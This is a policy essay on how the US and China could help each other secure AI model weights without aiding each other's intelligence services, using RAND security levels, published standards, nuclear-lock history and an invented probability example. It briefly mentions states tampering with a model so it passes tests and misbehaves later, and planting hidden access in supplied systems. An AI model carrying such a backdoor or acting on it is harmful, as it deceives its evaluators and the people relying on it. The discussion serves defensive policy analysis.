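# Which forms of AI security help reveal little to a rival's intelligence services

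## What can a state give away by helping a rival secure its AI?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers over enormous amounts of text and other data until the model performs well, and whoever copies the finished file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all the expense. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, and nobody can recall the copy.

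The United States and China both have reason to keep powerful models away from non-state attackers, meaning terrorist groups, criminal groups and individuals without a state's intelligence resources. The two governments discussed the problem at their Beijing summit in May 2026, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Each also has reason to want the other's models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, gives the American view of the motive, which is that China could use a stolen unreleased model to strengthen its military and hacking operations and speed up its own AI research. Either state could also sabotage the other's models, for instance by tampering with a model so that it passes its tests and misbehaves later.

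Rivals already try to get each other's technology by other means. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that China-based companies were distilling American models (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights. The public evidence is mostly about Chinese collection against American firms, but this may be due more to differences in what gets published than to differences in spying. American services also run large operations, and RAND cites press reports of 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone.

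Security help between such rivals is awkward because it can hinder the helper's own spying. Better security on a Chinese laboratory's servers keeps out a criminal gang, as the United States wants, but may also keep out the National Security Agency.

### Attackers and security levels

How awkward it is to help a rival secure its AI depends on whether the defences that stop criminals also stop states. The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money they involve. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), the protection a system needs against attacks of that class.

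| Class | Who typically attacks | Rough size of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
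| OC4 | Leading state services, in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
| OC5 | The top state services, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5 |

The important difference is between SL3 and SL4. At SL3 a laboratory keeps its weights in a few closely watched places, requires several people to approve sensitive actions, runs a programme against insider threats and has two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for models in production use, storage with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

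Of the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND catalogued, eight are probably infeasible for its three least capable categories of attacker (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for states. In theory, a helper could therefore advise a rival on all the defences it needs against criminals without discussing those eight.

In practice, each class of attacker can also do whatever the weaker classes can. A state service can therefore use a criminal's methods, and a sensible one will often try the easiest first. Closing ordinary holes deprives that service of some ways in, even if it has better tools in reserve. RAND's experts also disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, bringing a rival up to SL3 would shut the helper out completely.

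Recent assessments of the leading American laboratories count against the optimists. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its risk report that August, Anthropic had described state attackers who use new chains of unreported flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Both the assessments and the risk report indicate that a laboratory can be fairly safe from criminals and still open to a capable state, though they are judgements about defences, not records of break-ins.

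RAND has since extended the 2024 scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five attacker classes, renames the original levels "weight security levels" and adds five parallel levels for know-how, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. Know-how is harder to guard than a weight file of several terabytes because some of it can be passed on in a short conversation.

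AI may reduce the help a state can give a rival without hindering its own intelligence services. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's original report, expects in the 2025 proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will strengthen attackers with few resources. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. If criminals start to operate at OC4, keeping them out will take SL4 defences, which also hinder intelligence services.

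### Five forms of help

"Help" covers very different acts, and they bring the two sides into very different degrees of contact.

A published standard sets out what protections a system should have, and engineers in Beijing can read it as easily as those in San Francisco. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released as a preliminary draft in March, specifies a network with no outside connections. Within that network are "weight enclaves" whose physical links are too slow for anyone to steal the weights, even if other defences fail.

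Training gives the recipient's staff general skills without requiring access to the recipient's systems. For example, RAND's benchmark for SL2 includes teaching employees about configuration errors and their consequences, and a helper could offer that course to a rival's engineers. Such errors are not trivial. In March 2026, a misconfigured content system exposed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company meant to release it.

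An incident lesson is a general account of how a breach or near miss happened and what would have prevented it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. A lesson for other laboratories might be to restrict what contractors' accounts can reach. The lesson need not include technical indicators, which are traces of an attacker, such as an address or a file signature, that defenders can search for.

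In a joint audit, the rival, or a body that both sides accept, helps inspect one side's security. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes research into ways for third parties to verify a laboratory's security measures without access to the weights, and takes nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent. Too little access also causes problems, as Anthropic's complaint about RAND's assessment shows, because a laboratory can easily dispute the verdict of a reviewer who never got inside.

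In hands-on hardening, the helper's experts work on the defences of one particular system. The Cipher Brief article recommends a domestic version, in which a federal agency would provide tailored security services to American AI developers. Between rivals, it could mean American engineers fitting data-rate limits to the servers that hold a Chinese laboratory's model weights, or Chinese engineers doing the same for a laboratory in California.

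### What each side can lose

Exposure is what an act of help reveals about either side's actual defences, and it runs in both directions.

The recipient can learn how the helper protects itself. Engineers tend to recommend what they know, so detailed advice is a clue to what the helper uses in its own systems, and a conspicuous gap in the advice may be one too. Bucknall and colleagues argue that each laboratory's specific measures must stay confidential even where rivals agree on common technical frameworks. They cite cryptography, where countries have developed international standards together while keeping their own secure implementations.

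The helper can also learn how the recipient protects itself. Bucknall and colleagues describe inspectors who enter a data centre to certify how much computing power it contains. While there, they could note the installed hardware, its weaknesses and the types of security system in use. Letting outsiders test powerful models can also enable theft and tampering, according to a warning from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, summarised in ThreatCluster's *RUSI Report Highlights Security Risks in Frontier AI Safety Testing* (2026).

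Both kinds of exposure can happen through people. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human intelligence, including employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation. They were concerned with AI know-how, but the same danger applies to engineers who know how a laboratory's defences work. Joint work also passes on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down, so a reviewer cannot remove it from a document beforehand.

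Lost access means ways into a target that an intelligence service can no longer use because the help closed them. To get in, a service finds a flaw in widely used software, keeps it secret and uses it against one target after another. Finding the flaw may take a lot of resources, but RAND explains that each further use can take very few, although every use carries some risk that a defender will notice. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several such unreported flaws at any time.

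Security help can end the helper's own intelligence access to a rival's systems in several ways. The helper might disclose a flaw that its intelligence service exploits, so that the vendor repairs it. The recipient might adopt a measure that makes the flaw useless, such as disconnecting the weights from the network, or might improve its monitoring and find a long-standing intrusion. Disclosure probably loses the helper the most access, because the rival's ministries and armed forces use some of the same software as its AI laboratory. When they install the repair, the helper's service loses targets that had nothing to do with AI.

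Planted access is a hidden way into a system that a helper could leave in anything it supplies or touches. RAND lists intentional backdoors in products among its attack routes and mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Bucknall and colleagues describe a variant for joint projects, in which a state that helps build a tool for verifying an agreement could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake its own compliance. They suggest building such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. That remedy suits shared software much better than the inside of a rival's data centre.

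If a helper plants access in the recipient's systems, its intelligence service gains at the recipient's expense. The possibility of planted access can also hurt an honest helper, because the recipient may refuse its offer.

Help can also make the recipient's AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns of this for AI safety research, where a method that makes a model better behaved may also make it more useful. Advice on locks and access rules carries less of that risk. The risk limits what a helper can share when explaining a protection would also reveal how it builds or runs its models. For example, the bandwidth cap in the SL5 draft may rule out training one model across several distant sites, at least as developers do it now. A laboratory that had found a way to do such training under the cap could hardly teach the security measure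 without revealing the training method.

### Why the helper and the recipient fear different things

A state that helps a rival secure its AI worries about revealing its own defences, losing its access to the rival, and perhaps giving up some technical lead. Similar concerns shaped American policy on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, partly, according to Bucknall and colleagues, because the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. With Pakistan, however, RAND recounts that American officials feared better control over its weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness.

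The recipient worries most about exposing its systems and about planted access, because the helper's engineers see and handle those systems. It would also struggle to detect planted access. RAND describes state services using new kinds of attack for years or decades before anyone else discovered them, so a clean inspection after the engineers leave is only weak evidence that they planted nothing.

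The helper knows roughly what access it has to the recipient's systems and can work out privately what it would lose by helping to secure them. It cannot raise that loss in a negotiation without admitting that it already has access. The recipient can guess this, and so has reason to suspect that the helper will leave out the measures that would close its own routes in. Even a generous offer does not remove the suspicion, because a service with a second way in can give up the first. The recipient's own engineers can judge a written recommendation before acting on it, without letting anyone from the other side into the building. If a foreign team has already installed a device, the engineers have to find whatever the team may have hidden in it.

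## How can the intelligence cost of a form of help be estimated?

Researchers have studied what rivals risk when they cooperate on AI safety, when their experts meet to discuss it, and when their inspectors visit each other's weapons sites. This work covers most of the costs of security help, but not the access that the helper's own intelligence service loses. Anyone comparing forms of help has to add that cost.

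### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks for a state that works with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance the most capable AI systems worldwide, including their dangerous abilities. It might help the rival's AI more than the state's own. It might expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need to know in detail how that infrastructure works. The work might also give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by inserting a backdoor into a system that both sides use.

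They consider these risks in four areas of work. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system or its hardware. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test a model's abilities and safety.

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Favours the rival's AI | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
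|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rate best because they mostly record what all the parties already know, and because writing them doesn't require access to the other side's systems. Their exposure rating is low only if the documents stay general. Detailed best practices on national security would reveal more. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals avoid such subjects, and also note that states and companies have used standard-setting to promote their own interests.

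Verification rates nearly as well as protocols, since it mostly confirms claims already made. The parties can also agree beforehand on what to check. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory, certified the sensors and fixed their resolution in advance. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off or supply its own plane. Verification rates worse than protocols on exposure and harm, because inspectors may see more than they need and a partner can hide flaws in a joint tool.

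Evaluations can require specialist knowledge of weapons or hacking, which a state would not want to pass on. Testers also use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and these make the model more useful. Shared infrastructure is the riskiest form of help. A state may have to reveal how its existing national systems work in order to build on them, and a partner could tamper with the shared computers or use them to develop something harmful.

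Published standards count as protocols in this scheme. Incident lessons come close, since the scheme also treats common rules for reporting AI incidents as protocols. Joint audits are a kind of verification. Hands-on hardening has no real counterpart, though infrastructure is the nearest. Hardening is probably riskier than infrastructure because the helper works on the machines that hold the recipient's most valuable models, rather than on a shared system built for research.

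The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They are useful for ranking forms of help, but not for measuring how much worse one is than another. No area was rated "high", but this does not mean that cooperation is generally safe, because all four areas were ones where cooperation had already begun or had prominent advocates.

RAND's commentary on engaging with China proposes the simpler rule that nontechnical subjects carry less risk than technical ones. Its examples of nontechnical subjects include risk-management frameworks, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and lessons from running a government safety institute. The rule makes sense if the worry is that China will build better AI, but it is less reliable for security. Background checks on staff are largely nontechnical, yet a laboratory that improves them may shut out a foreign intelligence service that relies on recruiting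 insiders.

### What rivals' experts can safely discuss

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) considers what American and Chinese experts can discuss in "track II" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between private citizens. It distinguishes two ways these talks can do damage. "Proliferation" spreads knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" reveals how capable a country's AI already is, against its government's wishes. For example, a participant who mentions that an unreleased model is good at hacking has disclosed a capability, even if nobody learns how to build such a model.

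They judge the following topics unlikely to do either, provided that participants stay away from non-public technical details.

| Theme | Lower-risk topics |
|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (attacks by friendly testers); new best practices; overall safety frameworks |
| National rules | Lessons from regulation; which risks one country can handle alone |
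| International rules | Which risks need joint action; new institutions or agreements; red lines |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Some protective measures, such as norms for publishing research; joint institutions like those for nuclear materials; ways to share AI's benefits safely |
| Safety risks | How catastrophic accidents or misuse could happen; implications of recent safety research |
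| Technical safety | Safe interaction between AI systems; stopping systems from seeking power; detecting abnormal behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Rules for rigorous testing; technical details of tests for a model's ability to evade human oversight |

The list includes little about security. Guest and Williams advise participants to discuss protective measures only if knowing a measure in detail does not make it easier to bypass. Publication norms meet this condition, since a spy gains little from knowing a journal's policy on dangerous findings, but details of how a laboratory secures its model weights might not.

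This test is more useful for security help than a list of topics, because a government can apply it to each fact it is thinking of sharing. A good encryption method passes because its strength depends on a secret key, so the method can be public. A map of a laboratory's alarms fails because an intruder could use it to avoid them.

Asking for security help can also reveal how capable a developer's models are. Guest and Williams note that when a developer starts testing for a dangerous ability, or suddenly increases its precautions, rivals may infer that its models are close to having that ability. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which called for stronger protection of its weights once its models reached a higher risk level. Tighter security could therefore reveal an advance that outsiders might not otherwise notice. Likewise, a Chinese laboratory that asked the Americans for help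 to reach SL4 would suggest to them, even if they refused, that it had, or soon expected, a model worth protecting at that level.

### The cost that these frameworks leave out

Guest and Williams exclude espionage against the participants, for example when attending a meeting makes someone easier to spy on, but say they would welcome an analysis of it. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that their list of four risks is complete. Neither group counts the loss of a helper's own access for spying on the rival. Guest and Williams give "protection against espionage" as an example of a practice that would reduce proliferation, which makes it a benefit in their terms, even though it reduces the access of the service doing the espionage.

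ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* has the same gap. It reports a poll in which experts who had taken part in official or unofficial US–China dialogues rated twelve possible topics for government talks on feasibility and value. A topic could score well on both and still meet strong opposition from an intelligence agency.

The omission is understandable, because most AI safety research doesn't close off anyone's access to a network, and the people who know what access an intelligence service has cannot publish it. But governments are familiar with this kind of assessment. Before a cyber operation, American military planners are supposed to weigh its benefits against the risk to intelligence collection, which they call "intelligence gain/loss". A government could do the same before helping a rival, since repairing a network can end a spy's access to it, just as damaging it can.

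Scholars of arms control have studied the opposite problem, which is what the inspected side gives up. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle. It must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Vaynman develops the idea in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), calling the trade-off "severe" if slightly more intrusive monitoring exposes serious vulnerabilities and "mild" if it exposes few. Forms of security help differ in the same way. A recipient should care how much more it must reveal for each increase in protection, and the helper should care how much access that increase requires.

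### Five questions to ask about any form of help

These studies suggest that before a government offers or accepts help, it could ask how specific the help is, whether it requires people on site, whether it passes on tacit knowledge, who else receives it, and whether the helper can withdraw it.

Specific help usually protects better than vague help but also reveals more. The advice "Limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights" describes an outcome that a laboratory can achieve in many ways. An attacker can make more use of details such as the make of the limiting device and its settings. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols suit governments especially well when they specify outcomes and leave the actions open. Vague advice also preserves more of the helper's own access to the recipient's systems, since the recipient has to find its own mistakes and will probably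 miss some.

Help that puts people on site reveals more, because visitors notice more than they came to see. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* gives the example of an inspector who comes to look at a battleship and might also learn something from the rest of the naval base, or even from the dust on their shoes. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

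Negotiators struggled with this problem in the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have given assurance, but they would also have given both sides chances to spy. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

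Neither government can screen tacit knowledge in advance. During a month of joint work, the helper's engineers may learn which alarms the recipient's staff ignore and who has the authority to override a rule. These practices can outlast several generations of equipment, so knowledge of them can stay valuable just as long.

Sharing help with more recipients can raise one intelligence cost and lower another. A public document can make the helper lose access to many targets at once, as repairing widely used software does. But its writers know that people they do not trust will read it, so they have reason to leave out anything specific to their own defences.

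A helper can recall its engineers or stop running a course, but it cannot make the recipient forget what it learned or undo a repair. Nor can the recipient take back what the helper's staff saw, and that information may become more revealing with time. Daley warns of this in monitoring AI development, where a state has to consider what a rival might use future AI systems to infer from stored data. Some help is easier to withdraw, such as a monitoring service the helper runs from its own offices. But the recipient would then depend on a rival for its security and give that rival a permanent view of its network, so it would have good reason to refuse it.

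### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the costs interact. Suppose an AI laboratory has five ways in, and each would work with probability 0.3 in a given year, independently of the others. Criminals can use two of them, the "common" ways, while a state's intelligence service can use all five.

An attacker fails only if every available way fails. The criminals fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they succeed with probability 0.51. The state service fails with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so it succeeds with probability of about 0.83. The table compares three kinds of help, and in each case the state service belongs to the helper.

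| Situation | Criminals get in | State service gets in |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| A standard closes the two common ways | 0 | 0.66 |
| Hardening closes four ways, including both common ones | 0 | 0.30 |
| The helper closes the two common ways on site and learns enough to raise another way to 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 |

The standard shuts out the criminals completely, and it lowers the yearly chance that the helper's service gets in by only 0.17. The service loses access only in years when a common way in would have worked and its three other ways would all have failed, which has a probability of 0.51 × 0.7³, or 0.17. Hardening lowers the service's chance by 0.53, about three times as much, and keeps out no more criminals.

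In the last case, the helper sends its own people to do the work the standard describes. Its intelligence service regains most of the lost access through what they learn, so its chance of access falls by only 0.03. This favors the helper. The recipient would do better to follow the standard itself, which would protect it equally well from criminals and better from the helper. But it is still better off than with no help, and might accept if its engineers could not apply the standard themselves.

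The weakest assumption is that the ways in are independent. A state service may begin with a common method, such as a stolen password, and use its more advanced tools only once it is inside. If one of the three other ways depends on such a start, the standard closes that one too, and the service's chance of access falls from 0.66 to 0.51. If all three do, the helper loses all its access, even though the standard was meant to stop criminals.

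Ways into a laboratory can also be linked because its vigilance affects them all. Suppose that each way works with probability 0.5 in a careless year and 0.1 in a careful one, and that the two kinds of year are equally likely. Each way's average chance of working is still 0.3, but the standard lowers the service's chance of getting in from 0.69 to 0.57, a loss of 0.12. The helper therefore loses less than in the original example if the ways tend to work in the same years, but may lose much more if the advanced ways need the common ones to get started. The helper's intelligence service can check its own operations to see which kind of link exists, while outsiders mostly have to guess.

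The result also depends on the assumption that every way in is equally likely to work. If each common way works with probability 0.5 and each of the others with only 0.1, the service starts with almost the same chance as before, 0.82, but the standard now cuts it to 0.27. That is as large a loss as hardening caused in the original example. The loss therefore depends heavily on how good the service's advanced methods are. A state with weak ones relies on the same openings as criminals, so it loses more when the standard closes them.

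The service may also find new ways in, so its loss may last only as long as the search takes. Criminals may improve too. If AI tools let them use two of the three ways in that the standard leaves open, their chance of getting in returns to 0.51. Hardening would then have a real advantage over the standard, because it leaves only one way open and keeps their chance at or below 0.30.

The example also covers only one target. If other organisations with similar weaknesses adopt the standard, the service loses 0.17 at each of them. With three adopters, the total loss about equals the loss from hardening a single laboratory, and with four it is larger.

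## What do openly published standards give away?

A published standard sets a minimum that many different systems can meet. A laboratory that follows one still has to choose its equipment and decide which alarms will wake someone at night and who may override a rule. None of those choices appears in the public document, so a spy who reads it learns only the minimum that a compliant laboratory should have in place.

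### Why defenders can publish a design

Cryptographers have long separated what an enemy may know from what must stay secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in France, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy has obtained a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret that the users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, and a compromised key is far quicker to replace than a whole system.

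The Advanced Encryption Standard, which the United States adopted in 2001 after an open competition, follows Kerckhoffs's principle, and anyone can read how it works. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years, on average, to find the right one. In 2003 the American government approved the versions with longer keys for its own top-secret information, although its rivals could read the standard too.

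Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes before anyone depends on a design. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. In July 2026, researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens it, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes, but the attack affected no system in use.

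The principle fits the security of a whole laboratory less well. Partial knowledge of a laboratory's defences is useful to an intruder, whereas a nearly correct guess at an encryption key is not. Suppose the defences involve ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether the night shift checks a certain log. There are 1,024 combinations, but an intruder who can test each choice separately needs only ten tests. A laboratory also cannot change its building and working habits as easily as a cryptographer can change a key. It has to keep its configuration secret for longer, and can be less confident of succeeding.

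A standard can protect people against an attack without revealing that the attack exists. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, which the American government adopted in 1977, to resist differential cryptanalysis, a way to search for the key by comparing how pairs of related messages encrypt. IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA) agreed to keep the reasons for the design secret, because explaining them would have revealed the method. Academic researchers published it only around 1990. In the meantime, the cipher's design protected everyone who used it, including people the NSA would have liked to spy on.

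### Outcomes and settings

Like any other advice, a standard gives away least when it specifies only the result to be achieved. Suppose a standard limits the data that can leave a laboratory's weight servers to a gigabyte a day. A spy would need 2,000 days (about five and a half years) to remove a two-terabyte model through that connection, and would gain almost nothing from knowing the limit. But if the standard also names the device that enforces the limit and its software version, a spy can buy the device, search it for flaws at leisure and use any flaws found against every laboratory that complied.

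A standard that names a product also causes a problem between rivals, because a Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to install an American device on its most valuable servers. If the standard specifies only the required result, each side can buy from suppliers it trusts, which gives the other side one less opportunity to build in hidden access.

Even some exact settings are harmless to publish. The US Defense Department publishes detailed configuration guides for common software. Its guide for Windows 10 requires computers to lock an account for at least 15 minutes after at most three wrong passwords. An attacker who reads this learns to avoid the lock by trying only two passwords every 15 minutes, but that allows just 192 guesses a day, far too few to crack a good password.

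Alarms work partly by surprise. If a laboratory's monitoring reacts when an employee copies more than ten gigabytes, an insider who knows the figure will copy nine. A standard should therefore leave each laboratory to choose its own alarm thresholds. It can safely publish limits like the one on the weight servers, which physically slows theft even when the attacker knows the number.

If a standard leaves the choice of method to the laboratory, a weak laboratory may buy the wrong device or set it up badly, and may not find out until somebody breaks in.

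### How the United States shared the idea of nuclear locks

The best-known case of one rival giving another a security idea is that of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The United States first wanted them for its own weapons in Europe, many of which were held by allied forces or kept near them. Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, show officials worrying about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". On 6 June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

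The idea reached the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963 through open or nearly open channels. A magazine article discussed it. Then in December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control symposium at the University of Michigan. He intended the speech for a Soviet audience as well. In 1963 the subject came up at a meeting of Pugwash, a series of unofficial conferences where scientists from both blocs had discussed nuclear dangers since 1957. Americans there could explain the idea to Soviet scientists in person.

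The American motive was that an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed as many Americans as an authorised one. RAND also argues that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Pugwash had existed for six years by the time it was useful for this purpose.

Disclosure gave away little because the early locks were simple. Some were three-digit combination locks, and others were switches that kept a circuit in the weapon open until someone entered a short code. A competent engineer who heard that much could design a lock without seeing an American one.

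The locks also partly followed Kerckhoffs's principle. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) infers from the technical literature that the vital secret is not inside the device, so an enemy who takes one apart cannot learn how to arm the weapon. But a lock must also be hard to bypass, and the early versions were weaker in this respect. Bellovin reports that bypassing them was difficult but possible, and that some carried false markings to deceive anyone without the manual. Such markings work only while the enemy does not know about them. The United States could therefore safely share the principle of the lock, but had good reason to keep the wiring diagrams secret.

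Later, more complex locks sat deep inside the weapon and could permanently disable it if someone tampered with them. Explaining how they worked would have meant explaining much of the warhead, and the United States refused to share these locks with China and Pakistan.

It is less certain what the Soviets did with the idea. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied the case, says they had adopted such locks by the end of the 1960s. According to Bellovin, the United States offered them the technology in 1971 and they declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control between the military, the KGB and a political officer. Both accounts may be true, since a country with its own locks would have had little need for American ones and good reason to distrust them. If so, the episode is evidence for sharing ideas rather than equipment. The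 evidence is weak, though, because Bellovin's account is one line in a set of lecture slides.

The case is good evidence that a state can explain a protection to a rival without exposing its own defences. It is much weaker evidence about how much access to the rival's secrets the state would lose by helping, because a lock on a Soviet warhead restrained Soviet officers and did nothing to stop the Americans from intercepting Soviet messages. Better protection for Chinese model weights would directly hinder American spies.

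### A proposal for shared weight-security standards

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals jointly develop technical frameworks for securing model weights. The work would include cryptography designed for very large weight files and a common interface for hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and carry out encryption without releasing them. An interface specification lists the commands a device must accept and the responses it must give. An American and a Chinese manufacturer could build to the same specification without showing each other their circuits.

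The two sides would share only high-level protocols and standards, and each laboratory would keep its own security measures, model weights and weaknesses to itself. Bucknall and colleagues also mention research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to show that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the weights hidden.

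Standards that record common knowledge reveal little, but joint research is meant to produce knowledge that nobody has yet. Encrypting a stored file is an old problem with good public solutions, while protecting a model's weights as it runs is harder because the chips need them in a usable form. Engineers who worked on that together would soon discuss how their own servers run, and perhaps how to run large models cheaply. Exchanging written drafts in public would be slower, but each government could review its experts' drafts before publication.

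A common interface would also expose both sides to any flaw in its specification. The state that noticed a flaw first would have to choose between having it repaired, which would protect its own laboratories, and keeping quiet to exploit it. Using separate designs inside the devices would not help if the flaw lay in the commands themselves.

States can also use standards for commercial advantage. World trade rules require countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors have used these rules as cover for imposing certain telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, after largely pushing those standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. They regard such misuse as the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

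### Existing standards for AI security

Both countries already publish a good deal of guidance on AI security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance in 2024 on developing generative AI securely, including protecting model weights from unauthorised access and modification. In April 2024, the NSA and partner agencies from five countries released *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It recommends storing weights in isolation, for example in a separate, highly restricted part of the network or in a hardware security module.

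The NSA would presumably like to read the weights of Chinese models, yet it put its name to a document on protecting weights that any engineer in Beijing can download. It evidently judged that American and allied organisations would gain more from the advice than its own collectors would lose. The loss was probably small because the advice is general.

Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI then turned the code's 13 principles into a technical specification, and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The principles include tracking and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, monitoring how a system behaves and disposing of old models properly. Nearly all of them describe results or processes rather than products.

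The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. The code also lists specific protections, but developers may substitute others that achieve the same objective. Rivals would need a similar standard, one that sets a minimum against non-state attackers and leaves the method open.

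China's main standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Much of it concerns training data and the content of a model's answers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a standard with that word in its title may have little to do with preventing theft. This one does include some ordinary security measures, such as separating the computers used for training from those that serve the public. The committee behind the standard also published a governance framework in 2024 that lists theft of a model's parameters (its weights) as a risk. For general network security, Chinese organisations follow an older national scheme with five levels of protection.

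The American, European and Chinese documents overlap most on the basics, such as restricting access, checking suppliers and watching for intrusions. They also share a foundation in ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, which China has adopted as a national standard. The documents overlap much less on protecting weights against a capable attacker. None of these government documents goes into the detail that RAND's SL4 and SL5 would require. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does, but it is the work of private researchers. A joint US–China standard covering only the basics would therefore expose almost nothing new. It would mainly commit both sides to apply what they have already published.

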